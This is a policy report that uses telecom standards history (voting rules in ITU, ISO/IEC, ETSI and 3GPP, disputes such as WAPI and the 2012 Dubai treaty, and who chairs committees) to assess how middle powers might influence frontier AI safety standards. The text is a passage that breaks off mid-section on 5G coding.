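# What telecom standardization history predicts about middle-power influence over frontier AI safety standards

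## What do standards bodies do, and which countries are middle powers?

A technical standard is a document that sets out how a product, service or process should work, in enough detail for others to follow. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), uses a similarly broad definition that covers requirements, guidelines or characteristics of a product, service, process or system. Telecommunications depends on standards more than most industries do, because a phone from one maker has to work on a network from another. Since the 1980s, a few fairly small states, mostly Nordic, have played a large part in writing telecom standards, while some countries with much bigger economies have tried to do the same and gained little.

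Artificial intelligence now has standards committees too. The most capable models come mostly from companies in the United States and China, and governments elsewhere want to influence how those companies test their models, manage the risks and report failures. An AI safety standard is an agreed method or requirement for doing any of these. Telecom has a longer record of smaller states trying to write rules for a technology that larger states also wanted to control. How far that record applies to AI depends partly on the kind of standard.

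### Four kinds of standard

An interface standard specifies how two pieces of equipment or software exchange signals or data. In telecom, for example, 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies, develops the 4G and 5G specifications, which define what a handset transmits, when, and on which channel. In AI, an industry consortium called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity publishes a format for attaching a record of origin to an image or video, so that one company's software can read the record that another company's image generator attached.

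A measurement standard is a procedure for getting a number that two laboratories will agree on. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE publish one for measuring the radio energy that a phone deposits in its user's head. The laboratory places the phone against a plastic head full of liquid that absorbs radio waves roughly as tissue does, and a robot arm moves a probe through the liquid. In AI, ISO/IEC 5259-2, published by the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers measures of data quality for machine learning. An agreed test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon would also be a measurement standard.

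Management process standards concern how an organisation runs itself. ISO/IEC 27011, for example, covers how a telecom operator should organise its information security. The AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which ICC treats as the cornerstone of the international AI standards. An organisation that adopts it must show that it can evaluate and reduce risks, document its data properly and communicate with partners and customers, and independent auditors can check that it does. The auditors certify a set of procedures, and they can do this without testing a frontier model.

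A safety threshold separates what is acceptable from what is not, or models that need extra care from models that do not. In the phone example, American regulators allow 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over one gram of tissue, while the European limit is 2 watts per kilogram, averaged over ten grams. The closest equivalent in AI is a legal threshold based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. South Korea uses 10<sup>26</sup>, together with two further conditions. A model between the two figures is therefore presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but falls outside the Korean rule, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out. Both figures only determine which developers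 have extra duties, and neither sets a limit on dangerous capability.

The best-known telecom standards are interfaces, while most of what people mean by AI safety standards consists of measurement methods, management processes and thresholds. A phone whose manufacturer ignores an interface standard cannot place a call, but an AI model still runs well if its developer ignores these other kinds of standard, so the developer suffers only if a regulator or customer penalizes the omission.

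### How a proposal becomes a standard

Procedures vary between standards bodies, but a standard usually starts with a contribution, a technical document in which a participant typically proposes text or a design. A working group discusses it alongside competing contributions, and an editor turns the material the group keeps into a draft. The draft then goes through further rounds of discussion, sometimes for years. Approval normally requires consensus, which means that nobody sustains an objection, even if some participants are not in favour. ICC notes that the body then reviews each standard periodically and revises, confirms or withdraws it.

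The chair of a working group judges whether consensus exists. Baron and Kanevskaia's *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* describes this as the most important leadership role in standards bodies. Chairs coordinate the work, are the first to hear complaints about procedure, and decide whether to call a vote. Some have delayed or stalled discussion in their own groups. At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, a chair can also suspend a meeting, but may authorise a vote only as a last resort. Standards bodies have few staff, so volunteers fill these posts, and many of them work for companies with a financial stake in the result.

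A finished standard is not binding by itself. Governments can write it into law, but the main test of its quality is whether the market adopts it, according to *Small yards, big tents* (Kerry, 2024). The EU's harmonised standards fall between legal requirement and voluntary adoption. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard to support a particular law. Once the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with that law. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. Schwab and colleagues found no harmonised standard for general-purpose models, the class that includes frontier models, as of summer 2026.

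### Who gets a seat

Baron and Kanevskaia sort standards bodies into four models of membership, which real organisations often mix.

| Model | Examples | Who takes part | Basis of the body's authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National delegations | ITU, ISO, IEC | Delegations or committees that represent countries | Recognition by governments |
| Partnership of regional bodies | 3GPP, oneM2M | Companies and others that belong to a regional body, such as Europe's ETSI | Balance between commercial interests and between regions |
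| Association of professionals | IEEE | Engineers, who may also represent an employer | Open procedures and elected leaders |
| Informal group of experts | Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Anyone interested, without formal membership | Technical merit and free participation |

Standards bodies differ mainly in how directly a government can act in them. In the ITU, a national delegation speaks for the state. ISO and IEC also give each country one national body with one vote, but the national position is mostly a consensus among domestic companies. In all three, a small country formally has the same rights as a large one. In 3GPP the participants are largely companies, and voting weight generally depends on a member's size and financial contribution, so a state with no telecom industry has no obvious way to take part. At IEEE and the IETF, a country's influence depends on the engineers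 who live or work there. The IETF expects them to set aside their employer's position.

These norms may not always hold. Baron and Kanevskaia stress that under all four models, participants are individuals sent by their employers, and they cite repeated accusations that chairs favoured their own company's proposals. The formal AI committees follow the first model. The main one, SC 42, is a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC whose members are national bodies.

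### What makes a country a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is, but writers on AI use the term more narrowly. In *a roadmap for ai middle powers*, Leicht applies it to most advanced economies other than the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues start from that usage but drop the requirement of wealth, because it would exclude countries such as Kenya and Nigeria that are drafting demanding AI rules. They define an AI middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability) but is important as a market, a regional influence or a rule-maker.

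Under their test for the first half of the definition, no developer headquartered in the jurisdiction may have trained a general-purpose model at the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 (10<sup>26</sup> operations), based on outside estimates of training compute as of July 30, 2026. They reason that only a developer's host can regulate at the point where a model acquires its capabilities, while any other jurisdiction has to govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". This slightly overstates the EU's weakness, because its AI Act places duties on any company that offers a model on the European market. Still, the weakness is real and common to middle powers, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the similar premise that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone.

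The United Kingdom is the hardest country to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), a commentary by Broderick McDonald and two co-authors for the British defence think tank RUSI, calls it the only leading Western frontier lab outside the US. Read literally, the headquarters test would disqualify Britain. Britain passes only if the developer is taken to be Google, the American company that bought DeepMind in 2014. That seems the better reading, because the owner has the final say over the lab's models. The think tank Chatham House lists the sale as a major strategic loss for the same reason. McDonald and co-authors still count the UK as a middle power, as do Schwab and colleagues and the British government. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the technology secretary,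 Liz Kendall, places Britain alongside France, Germany and Canada. However, British law does reach the lab's offices and staff, which gives the British government a kind of access that the Canadian and Australian governments lack.

France was below the line in July, but Schwab and colleagues call it a boundary case because of Mistral, a Paris company that trains its own general-purpose models. In October Mistral launched Large 4, a trillion-parameter open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents the launch as a bid to overtake the Chinese open models. *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) reports that Large 4 made France third in the world for the capability of its models.

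Whether that ends France's time as a middle power depends on the model's training compute, which can't be determined from the parameter count alone. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, a token being a fragment of text. If the model used all trillion parameters on every token, it would pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations after about 17 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount of training data. But many models of this size use only a small share of their parameters at a time. With 50 billion active, reaching the same threshold would take about 330 trillion tokens. Third place among countries also doesn't show how far France is behind second. This report keeps France on the list of middle powers, though that could soon change.

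Canada is a simpler case. Its main developer, Cohere, was also below the threshold. Chatham House groups Cohere with Mistral as leading labs with substantial backing from their home governments.

South Korea counts as a middle power today, but its government is investing to change that. In March 2027 it will start a frontier project with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of public investment, most of it for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin processors (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Participating companies must match the public money, and the declared aim is a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models. A separate contest to build a national foundation model continues, with two finalists due in February, but it is unclear how the two programmes will divide the work (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign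 model project*).

The EU as a bloc counts as a middle power for as long as France does, since Mistral is its strongest candidate for a frontier developer. Chatham House expects the EU to gain some autonomy by pooling resources but does not expect it to lead at the frontier. In *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warns that Europe will get "leftovers" if it gives up on frontier AI. The EU legislates as a bloc, but its member states have separate national bodies and votes in ISO and IEC.

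China is not a middle power in AI, but its telecom history is a useful contrast. It began by buying other countries' technology, then promoted its own alternatives for 3G and 4G, partly to avoid paying royalties. Later it encouraged its companies to work inside the international bodies instead. By the time Baron and Kanevskaia counted, Huawei sent more people than any other company to 3GPP, to the IETF and to the IEEE group behind Wi-Fi. China did all this with a vast home market and a government that directs standards policy, and a middle power has neither on that scale. Tactics that worked for China may therefore not work for Finland or Korea, and those that failed despite China's resources probably won't work for a smaller state either.

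### Four forms of influence

"Influence" is too vague to compare across countries and decades, so this report splits it into four things that an outsider can at least partly observe, and groups the evidence in the following sections by them.

- **Setting the agenda** means getting a committee to open a project, or to define the problem in a particular way. The traces are in the record of who proposed the work and who chaired it.
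- **Writing the text** shows up when a participant's contributions survive into the final document.
- **Blocking** means stopping or delaying a proposal, through a sustained objection, a chair's decision or a blocking minority, the smallest group of votes that can defeat it under the rules. It is the hardest to see, because people often withdraw ideas that they expect to lose.
- **Getting the standard used** happens mostly outside the committee, in products, networks, purchasing contracts and laws.

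A country can have one form of influence over standards without the others. In 2000 the ITU accepted China's 3G design, TD-SCDMA, as one of several international options, but hardly any operators outside China built networks with it. The EU's harmonised standards often adopt ISO and IEC documents, sometimes with changes, as Kerry notes. European law can therefore spread a text that Europeans did little to write.

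## How much is a vote worth in a telecom standards body?

Standards bodies rarely vote on technical questions, and when they do, the thresholds are usually high enough for a minority to block a proposal. A vote is therefore most useful for blocking a proposal, less useful for getting one adopted, and of very little use for getting an adopted standard into products. How large the minority must be and who can assemble it depend on each body's rules, which vary considerably.

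### Who votes, and with what weight

ITU gives each member state one vote, but a small state's objection to a technical standard counts for far more than its vote would. At ITU's treaty conferences, a proposal needs more than half of the votes cast. Technical standards, which ITU calls Recommendations, are approved differently. If a draft has policy or regulatory implications, the secretariat first asks member states whether a study group may consider it for approval, and at least 70% of those that reply must agree. The draft then passes only if no delegation at the meeting opposes it. ITU lists Q.5015, on confidential computing at the edge of mobile networks, as approved through this procedure by Study Group 11 on 3 March 2026. Purely technical drafts follow a lighter procedure, in which two opposing states can stop a text.

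Each national body has one vote in ISO and IEC. A draft standard needs a two-thirds majority among the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count.

ETSI has two voting systems. On most technical decisions its members vote directly, and a company's votes rise with its telecom turnover, so a multinational has dozens of votes and a small firm has one. On formal European Standards the national standards bodies vote, and larger countries have more votes. Both systems require 71% of the weighted votes. Under a 2022 EU regulation, only the national bodies may take the main decisions on standards requested by the European Commission. The Commission had worried that non-European companies had too much say over standards that support European law.

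3GPP's current working procedures, which took effect on 13 January, give every voting member one vote (3GPP, 2026). The weighting by size and financial contribution that Baron and Kanevskaia describe applies to ETSI, which provides 3GPP's secretariat, and not to 3GPP itself. A large company can still gain more votes by enrolling its subsidiaries as separate members through several of the seven regional and national partner bodies. Since February 2024, a corporate group has been limited to 16 votes in any ballot, with at most eight through one partner.

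A member organisation gains the right to vote in a group at the second ordinary face-to-face meeting its delegates attend, and loses it after missing three in a row (the rules for online meetings differ slightly). Anyone who follows a face-to-face meeting remotely cannot vote or object. Each group keeps its own voting list. *Unpacking 3GPP standards* (Baron, Gupta and Roberts, 2015) described 13 working groups, each meeting six to eight times a year on different continents. Keeping a vote in all of them requires a sizeable staff and travel budget.

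| Decision | Who votes | Weight | Needed to pass | Enough to block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ITU treaty conference | Member states | One each | More than half of votes cast | 50 of 100 |
| ITU Recommendation with regulatory implications | Member states | One each | No opposition at the meeting | 1 state |
| ETSI, most technical decisions | Companies and other members | By turnover | 71% of weighted votes | More than 29% of the weight |
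| ETSI, European Standards | National bodies | By country | 71% of weighted votes | More than 29% of the weight |
| 3GPP technical proposal | Member organisations | One each, capped per corporate group | 71% of votes cast | 30 of 100 |
| ISO/IEC draft standard | National bodies | One each | Two-thirds of participating members, and at most a quarter of all votes against | 10 of 36 |

### How many noes stop a proposal

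If 3GPP members cast 100 votes, a proposal passes with 71 in favour, so it takes 30 noes to block it. Abstentions do not count, so blocking a proposal takes fewer noes when fewer members vote. If the voting list has 300 organisations and only the 30% quorum votes, members cast 90 votes and 27 noes (9% of the list) are enough to block the proposal.

Two corporate groups at the cap have 32 votes between them, so Ericsson and Nokia, if each filled its quota, could block a proposal in a ballot of 100 votes without other support. The Swedish and Finnish governments, however, have no national vote there.

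An ISO/IEC draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes cast are against it. In a ballot with 36 votes cast, nine noes are exactly a quarter, so the draft can still pass. Ten noes are 27.8% and defeat it, even though the 26 votes in favour are more than two-thirds. The share needed to block a draft is close to 3GPP's, but in ISO/IEC ten small countries can supply it. Ten of the EU's 27 member states could defeat a draft in such a ballot if they all took part and voted no.

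The wording of the question also favours whoever prefers no decision. 3GPP requires its chairs to put questions in positive form, such as whether to approve a specification. If a group must choose between two options, the chair picks which one to put first, and the group votes on the other only if the first fails. Each option needs 71%, so a group that splits 60 to 40 will adopt neither unless some members vote for their second choice. Something similar happened in ETSI in January 1998, when neither of the two leading designs for third-generation radio reached 71%.

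The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington (ITIF, 2021) reports a common accusation that Chinese representatives vote as a bloc for the outcome their government prefers. Such a bloc could do little to pass proposals in 3GPP, where passing takes 71% of the votes, but it could block them if it were big enough. In 2014, Baron and colleagues counted 279 parent companies, of which 23 (about 8%) were members through China's partner body. Chinese participation has grown a lot since then, and subsidiaries vote separately, so that figure probably understates the share of votes a bloc could have today. The 2024 cap would not limit a national bloc, because it applies to companies under common ownership, not to companies from the same country.

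Votes are distributed differently at the top of 3GPP, where a Project Co-ordination Group manages the work programme, hears appeals and alone can amend the working procedures. Its seven partner bodies have one vote each: one from Europe (ETSI), two from Japan, and one each from Korea, India, China and the United States. The same 71% threshold applies, so five of the seven votes (71.4%) are enough. Europe, Japan, Korea and India could therefore formally rewrite the voting rules against American and Chinese opposition. But the group tries to decide by consensus, and ETSI's vote doesn't represent only European companies. Of the 279 parent companies in 2014, 230 belonged to ETSI, and they can't all have been European, since the United States was home to more 3GPP members than any other country.

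### How often 3GPP votes

3GPP's public *Elections and Technical Votes* covers March 2021 to May 2025 and contains 17 ballots on technical questions, about four a year. The other ballots, well over a hundred, were to elect chairs and vice-chairs. Baron and colleagues collected 301,316 contributions from 2005 to 2013, or more than 33,000 a year. If members still submit about that many, the groups hold one technical ballot for roughly every 8,000 contributions.

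Eight of the 17 ballots took place in 2021, when the pandemic had moved meetings online. The numbers are too small to prove anything, but delegates may find it harder to reach agreement when they cannot talk informally in person. 3GPP's rules recommend voting face to face "in order to encourage consensus". None of the 17 ballots took place in the radio groups, where participants spent more than half of all meeting hours, according to Baron and colleagues.

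Most ballots, then, elect people. A candidate for chair needs 71% in the first round, but if nobody reaches it, a plain majority decides a later round between two candidates, so a minority that could block a specification can't block an election. Because the chair has power over consensus and ballots, these elections may be the most valuable use of a vote in 3GPP. The rules limit how much one region can gain from them. Since February 2025, members with the same regional designation may normally hold no more than two of a working group's elected posts, which are a chair and up to two vice-chairs.

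### What the prospect of a vote does

Most disagreements end in redrafting. Any delegate can object to a contribution, and its authors then have to work with the objector and bring back a revised text, sometimes several times. Of the contributions that Baron and colleagues collected, the groups approved 27% and sent 24% back for revision, while another 7% were rejected or withdrawn. The groups only noted or never reached most of the others. The paper, two of whose three authors worked for Qualcomm, describes a vote as compulsory when consensus fails, but under the current rules the chair decides whether to call one.

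If a clear majority wants one approach and a small minority keeps objecting, the chair can also declare a working agreement, 3GPP's term for a tentative decision that lets work continue on the majority's approach. Opponents have until seven days before a designated later meeting to challenge it. A challenge leads to a formal vote, in which the agreement needs 71%. If it falls short, the group must reverse every change based on the agreement and go back to looking for consensus.

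Both sides therefore have something to lose. An objector who cannot find allies for 30% of the vote will lose the ballot, and will have irritated people whose support may be useful next time. The majority risks months of work if it has misjudged the room. How these calculations turn out is visible in 3GPP's *TSG Working Agreements*, a register that runs from August 2011 to August 2024. It contains 59 separate agreements:

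| Outcome | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody challenged the agreement in time | 37 |
| The sides compromised, or the objector gave up | 14 |
| A vote confirmed the agreement | 3 |
| A vote overturned the agreement | 5 |

Three of the 14 settled cases also appear in the list of ballots, so the distinction between a settlement and a vote is not entirely clear. But only eight disputes in 13 years clearly ended in a vote, and the minority won five of them.

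A large company can be overruled when it objects alone. Qualcomm opposed requirements for a 3.5 GHz band in 2011 and a power limit near public-safety frequencies in 2014, and in both cases the majority's text stood without a vote. But more companies can vote against a proposal than object to it openly. In March 2019 the radio plenary approved three changes over the sustained objection of two companies. When the agreement was put to a vote, it fell short of the required 71%, so far more members must have agreed with the two companies than had said so.

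A dispute over 6G shows how the threat of a vote can produce a compromise. Ofinno's *The 7 GHz Bandwidth Deal* (2026), a readout by a company that closely follows 3GPP's work, describes a disagreement about how wide a channel 6G devices should support at around 7 GHz. A wider channel carries more data but needs more complex and power-hungry hardware. The working group found 400 MHz preferable for the network, while most device chipmakers preferred 200 MHz. In February 2026 the group's chair declared a working agreement, someone challenged it, and the question went to the March plenary in Fukuoka.

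The delegates settled and cancelled the vote. The specifications will support both widths for data sent to the device, but devices need not support 400 MHz. For data sent from the device, the groups will study a maximum of 200 MHz and leave anything wider to a later release. By July, RCR Wireless (2026) described limits of 400 MHz to the device and 200 MHz from it as agreed. The chipmakers avoided a costly requirement, and the other side kept the wider channel in the standard. Either side might have got less from a vote, which could also have left 6G without an agreed figure and delayed the groups whose designs depended on one.

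A government can use regulation to get an option into a 3GPP specification without a vote, even if it has no companies on the committee. 3GPP's procedures require specifications to include options that reflect a regulatory requirement in one or more countries or regions, and the technical groups are not supposed to debate whether to include them. To make such an option the global default, the government still needs support in the committee. In 2014, European telecom administrations asked 3GPP to harmonise emission limits for phones in the 700 MHz band between Europe and other regions. A small minority opposed the resulting proposal, the chair declared a working agreement, and 3GPP recorded no challenge.

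### Three disputes between states

Companies do most of the fighting in 3GPP. Governments have usually fought openly over telecom and internet standards in ISO, IEC or ITU. In the three best-known of these disputes, the vote, or the lack of one, had less effect on what people later used than participants had hoped or feared.

In 2003 China announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to use WAPI, its own security protocol. Foreign manufacturers could implement it only by working with selected Chinese companies. The American government objected, and in 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely. China then submitted WAPI to ISO and IEC, where it competed with 802.11i, IEEE's security standard for Wi-Fi. In March 2006 the national bodies approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI, which fell far short of the two-thirds approval it needed. China appealed over the conduct of the ballot,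 but the result stood.

By then the market had largely settled on 802.11i. Products with it had been on sale since 2004, and in the same month as the ballot the Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry group that owns the Wi-Fi trademark, made 802.11i security compulsory for newly certified devices. Approving WAPI would have given China a better argument in trade disputes, since governments are expected to base technical regulations on international standards, but it would hardly have persuaded manufacturers elsewhere to replace something that already worked. WAPI survived in China despite the defeat. From 2009 Chinese regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi as long as they also supported WAPI. The first iPhones officially sold in China had no Wi-Fi, and later models supported both. China could get WAPI into phones sold at home because it controlled that market, but it couldn't require the protocol elsewhere.

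The second dispute was over the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty that ITU's members met in Dubai to revise in December 2012. Several governments wanted the new text to cover security, spam and aspects of the internet, while the United States and most European countries wanted to keep the internet out. ITU's leadership had promised to proceed by consensus, but on the last full evening Iran called for a vote on an African proposal to recognise a right of states to access international telecommunication services. The proposal passed by 77 votes to 33, with eight abstentions.

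The Dubai majority was exactly 70% of the votes cast. It won comfortably under ITU's rules for treaty conferences, but the same result would have narrowly failed in 3GPP. It would also have failed in ISO and IEC, because 30% voted against. Those bodies set high thresholds because a standard needs the cooperation of the people who will implement it, including those who voted against it. The Dubai majority soon had trouble getting that cooperation. The American and British delegations announced that they would not sign, and of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did and 55 did not. Canada, Japan, Australia and every EU member were among the 55, while South Korea and Brazil signed.

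The new regulations took effect in 2015 between the states that had accepted them, and the 1988 text still governs relations with the others. They brought no obvious change in how operators exchange internet traffic, which operators mostly arrange by private contract. The majority had enough votes to write the text, but much of the industry that would have had to change its practices was based in the states that refused it.

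The third dispute never reached a ballot. In 2019 Huawei, Chinese operators and a Chinese ministry asked ITU to begin work on "New IP", a redesign of the protocol that moves data across the internet. The IETF maintains the existing protocol, and Baron and Kanevskaia note that critics saw the proposal as a challenge both to the IETF's role and to developing internet standards without governments in charge. The IETF told ITU in 2020 that it saw no need for a new design. The United States and several European governments opposed the work, and ITU's study groups did not take it up under that name, though related ideas kept returning under other names.

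ITU works by consensus, so opponents of New IP could withhold their agreement instead of assembling a blocking minority. Smaller European states could do this as easily as the United States could. Huawei might still have built the design into its own equipment and sold it to willing operators without ITU's approval. But a network protocol is of limited use until other networks support it, and even if ITU had approved a Recommendation, operators in the opposing countries could have kept their existing protocol.

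## Who does the work in telecom committees, and does it bring influence?

Because 3GPP rarely votes on technical questions, most of its decisions depend on the delegates who write the documents and the chairs who run the meetings. Companies based in middle powers supply many of those delegates and chairs. It is harder to tell how much their work changes the result, because the companies that do most of it also tend to be large and own many patents.

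### Members, delegates and chairs

The parent companies in 3GPP in 2014 came from 37 countries. Baron and colleagues place 50 in the United States, 28 each in France and the United Kingdom, 25 in Germany and 21 in Japan. If we treat the members that joined through China's partner body as the Chinese firms, about three-quarters of the members came from outside the United States and China.

Of the 492 companies that sent someone to a meeting between 2005 and 2014, a third never submitted a contribution, and nine submitted 60% of the total. The concentration varies by subject. The ten busiest companies accounted for 47% of contributions in the group that writes service requirements and 79% in one of the core-network groups.

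Leadership posts are more concentrated than attendance. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, compared the people who attended 3GPP meetings from 2014 to 2017 with those who led them:

| Where the person lives | Share of attendance | Share of chairs and vice-chairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | 34% | 59% |
| North America | 24% | 17% |
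| China | 19% | 8% |
| Japan | 8% | 10% |
| South Korea | 8% | 1% |
| Elsewhere | 7% | 5% |

Baron and Kanevskaia assigned delegates to regions by place of residence, which they inferred largely from phone numbers, so a Huawei engineer in Munich counts as European. Seniority probably explains much of Europe's large share of the posts. The average chair or vice-chair had first attended 3GPP more than 12 years earlier and had been to 113 meetings, twice as many as the average attendee. A region that sent many new delegates in 2010 was therefore unlikely to have many chairs by 2015.

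The 20 organisations with the highest combined attendance at 3GPP and the IETF accounted for 52% of 3GPP's attendance and 82% of its chairs and vice-chairs. Thirteen of the 20, including Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and LG, come from countries that count as middle powers today. Five are American and two, Huawei and ZTE, are Chinese.

The balance among those companies has changed since 3GPP's early years. *Clubs and Standards* (Leiponen 2005) lists about 50 chair and vice-chair posts as of August 2000. Nokia held eight, Ericsson four and Samsung one. LG held none, and neither did Huawei or any other Chinese company. Companies from outside the United States held roughly three-quarters of the posts.

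3GPP's members filled most of its current leadership posts in 2025, including 17 of 18 chairs and 30 of 38 vice-chairs, according to 3GPP (2025). Samsung says its employees hold three chairs and five vice-chairs, which is one post in seven. One of them chairs the radio plenary, which approves the radio specifications. TelecomTV's *TSG RAN elects its new leadership team* gives the term as June 2025 to March 2027, which covers much of the early research on 6G. Nokia chairs the working group on the interfaces between base stations, Deutsche Telekom chairs the group on service requirements, and Huawei chairs the plenary for core networks and terminals. There seems to be no comparable public count of 6G contributions yet.

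Committee work takes a lot of skilled people's time. The attendance records that Baron and colleagues collected for 2005 to 2014 add up to 3.45 million hours, assuming eight-hour meeting days, or about 37 hours per person per meeting. A delegate who follows a single working group through six to eight meetings a year spends between five and a half and seven and a half working weeks in meetings, not counting preparation, travel or email. There seems to be no sound figure for the cost of keeping one expert in the process for a year. Leiponen suggests that taking part in one outside industry group can cost a company millions of dollars annually, but this is a loose upper estimate for a whole company and can't be converted into a cost per delegate.

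### Why counting contributions misleads

Contribution counts are a popular measure of who leads in telecom. IPWatchdog's *Unpacking 5G SEPs and Standards Contribution Data* (2021) presents them as an alternative to counting patents. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race* reports a 2026 ranking that combines both counts and puts those four companies at the top. The same article puts the market for 5G licences at $15 billion. A higher-ranked company can ask for more in licensing negotiations, so companies have a reason to submit more documents whether or not the standard needs them.

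The documents also vary widely in importance. About half of the contributions that Baron and colleagues collected were change requests, which propose exact edits to an existing specification. The rest include letters between groups, discussion papers, agendas and nominations. In 3GPP's own database of change requests from 1994 to 2012, 58% corrected errors or ambiguities and another 18% carried a change over from one release to another. Only about one in five added a feature or changed how something worked.

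A company can therefore submit many documents without shaping the design. In 2001 and 2002, by Leiponen's count, Ericsson submitted 364 change requests on its own, Nokia 244 and Motorola 169. Only four other companies submitted more than 100: the network operator Vodafone, the manufacturer Siemens, and the testing specialists Anite and Setcom. Testing produces many small corrections, and two of the five specifications with the most change requests describe how to test phones. Testing work is necessary, and an error in a test specification can be expensive, but doing this work gives a company little say over what the phone does.

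Co-signing inflates the numbers further. Counting signatures instead of documents raises the total for 2005 to 2013 by almost a third, to 396,028. A company that adds its name to a finished proposal may get the same credit as the one whose engineers spent months on the simulations. Revisions also inflate the count because each new version is a separate document, so a badly prepared proposal that takes three attempts can count three times.

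Some influential companies also submit relatively little. Bar and Leiponen (2014), in *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting*, point out that Qualcomm had declared more than 200 patents as essential by the early 2000s, yet joined fewer of the committees they studied than the average company in their sample.

Qualcomm also employed two of the three people who wrote the dataset paper by Baron and colleagues. The company earns much of its profit from patents on standards, so it benefits if regulators see 3GPP as the paper describes it, open and based on technical merit. The counts come from 3GPP's public files, so other researchers can check them. The paper's description of the process deserves more caution, because a low approval rate does not show that the groups approved the best proposals.

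### Do active companies get their way?

In 1990, before 3GPP existed, Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu published one of the first statistical studies of what makes a committee more likely to adopt one technology than another. According to Leiponen's summary, a proposal did better if its backers were large, submitted many contributions and included buyers with market power. Technical superiority and the number of existing users had no significant effect. Fiedler, Larrain and Prufer (2023) treat the result as indirect evidence that committees consider more than technical quality, which seems fair. But quality is hard to measure, and companies presumably write more contributions for proposals they already expect to win, so the study can't establish that the extra contributions helped.

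Leiponen studied industry consortia, which companies set up outside the committee to develop or promote a particular technology. Motorola belonged to more than 30 wireless industry organisations in 2002. In a consortium, companies can look for allies and settle their differences before a proposal reaches 3GPP, where a new feature needs at least four supporting members to enter the work programme. By then, a company outside the consortium may find it hard to reopen what its members have settled.

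Her 2005 paper covers 122 companies, about half of 3GPP's parent members. She compared their consortium memberships in 2000 with their achievements in 3GPP over the next two years, controlling for size, patents, private alliances and industry. Each additional consortium membership was associated with about 25% more chair and vice-chair posts. Companies with more memberships also got a larger share of their change requests approved. Japanese companies did better on both measures than the other factors would predict, so being based outside the United States and Europe was not in itself a handicap.

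This does not prove that consortia cause success, because a company that cares a great deal about a standard will both join more consortia and work harder in 3GPP. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, found stronger causal evidence by following companies over time and using two events that changed their connections, a merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian firms. She concluded that participating in consortia led companies to contribute more to new specifications, and that contacts made there helped them change specifications already under way. This is probably the best evidence that organised effort outside the committee increases influence within it.

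Latecomers may also find it difficult to find partners. Bar and Leiponen studied the 3GPP radio group from 2000 to 2003, when its members formed a small committee to develop each new feature. They followed 44 companies through 64 of these committees to learn what made a company join. Two companies had a direct tie if they had already served on a committee together, and an indirect tie if they had a partner in common.

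On average, a company had a 12% chance of joining any given committee. Each new direct tie that joining would have required cut the odds by 77%, which would lower a 12% chance to about 3%. Each new indirect tie raised the odds by 17%, so a company would need nine or ten of them to make up for one unfamiliar partner (or about 14, by another calculation in the same paper). Companies were also more likely to join when their patents were in different fields from the proposer's, which suggests that they joined partly to learn.

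A newcomer without committee partners therefore starts at a disadvantage, though established companies may make an exception for one with many contacts of its own. The study explains who joins committees but not who wins inside them. It also leaves out proposals that never attracted enough supporters to form a committee, which might show even more clearly how hard it is for outsiders to get started.

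The evidence suggests that a person's experience matters more than their employer in the choice of chairs. Baron and Kanevskaia examined 110 appointments to lead existing 3GPP groups, comparing each person appointed with everyone else who had attended that group in the previous year. Each additional meeting of the group that a person had attended in that year raised their odds of appointment by about 77%. People from the five most active companies had about 3.6 times the odds of people from outside the top 20, but Baron and Kanevskaia could not distinguish this advantage from zero after allowing for each person's experience and patents.

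They also tracked people who changed jobs. Moving to a leading company did not consistently improve their chances of becoming a chair in 3GPP, but it did in the IETF, even though participants there are supposed to speak only for themselves.

The employer still has a large indirect effect, as Baron and Kanevskaia acknowledge. Engineers gain experience by attending meetings, and a company usually pays for the trips. A company that can send the same person for 12 years will produce more plausible candidates than one that sends somebody new each time. The research centre behind the study received some of its funding from Qualcomm and Intel, which both compete for influence in 3GPP. The study's main finding suits large companies, but its comparison with the IETF is less favourable to them.

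### How 5G got two error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to each message so that the receiver can correct any bits that the radio link corrupts. A phone and a base station must use the same code, so 3GPP has to choose one for each type of signal. In 3G and 4G, turbo codes protected most of the data. For 5G, their two main rivals were LDPC (low-density parity-check) codes, which Robert Gallager devised at MIT around 1960, and polar codes, which Erdal Arıkan of Bilkent University in Ankara published in 2009.

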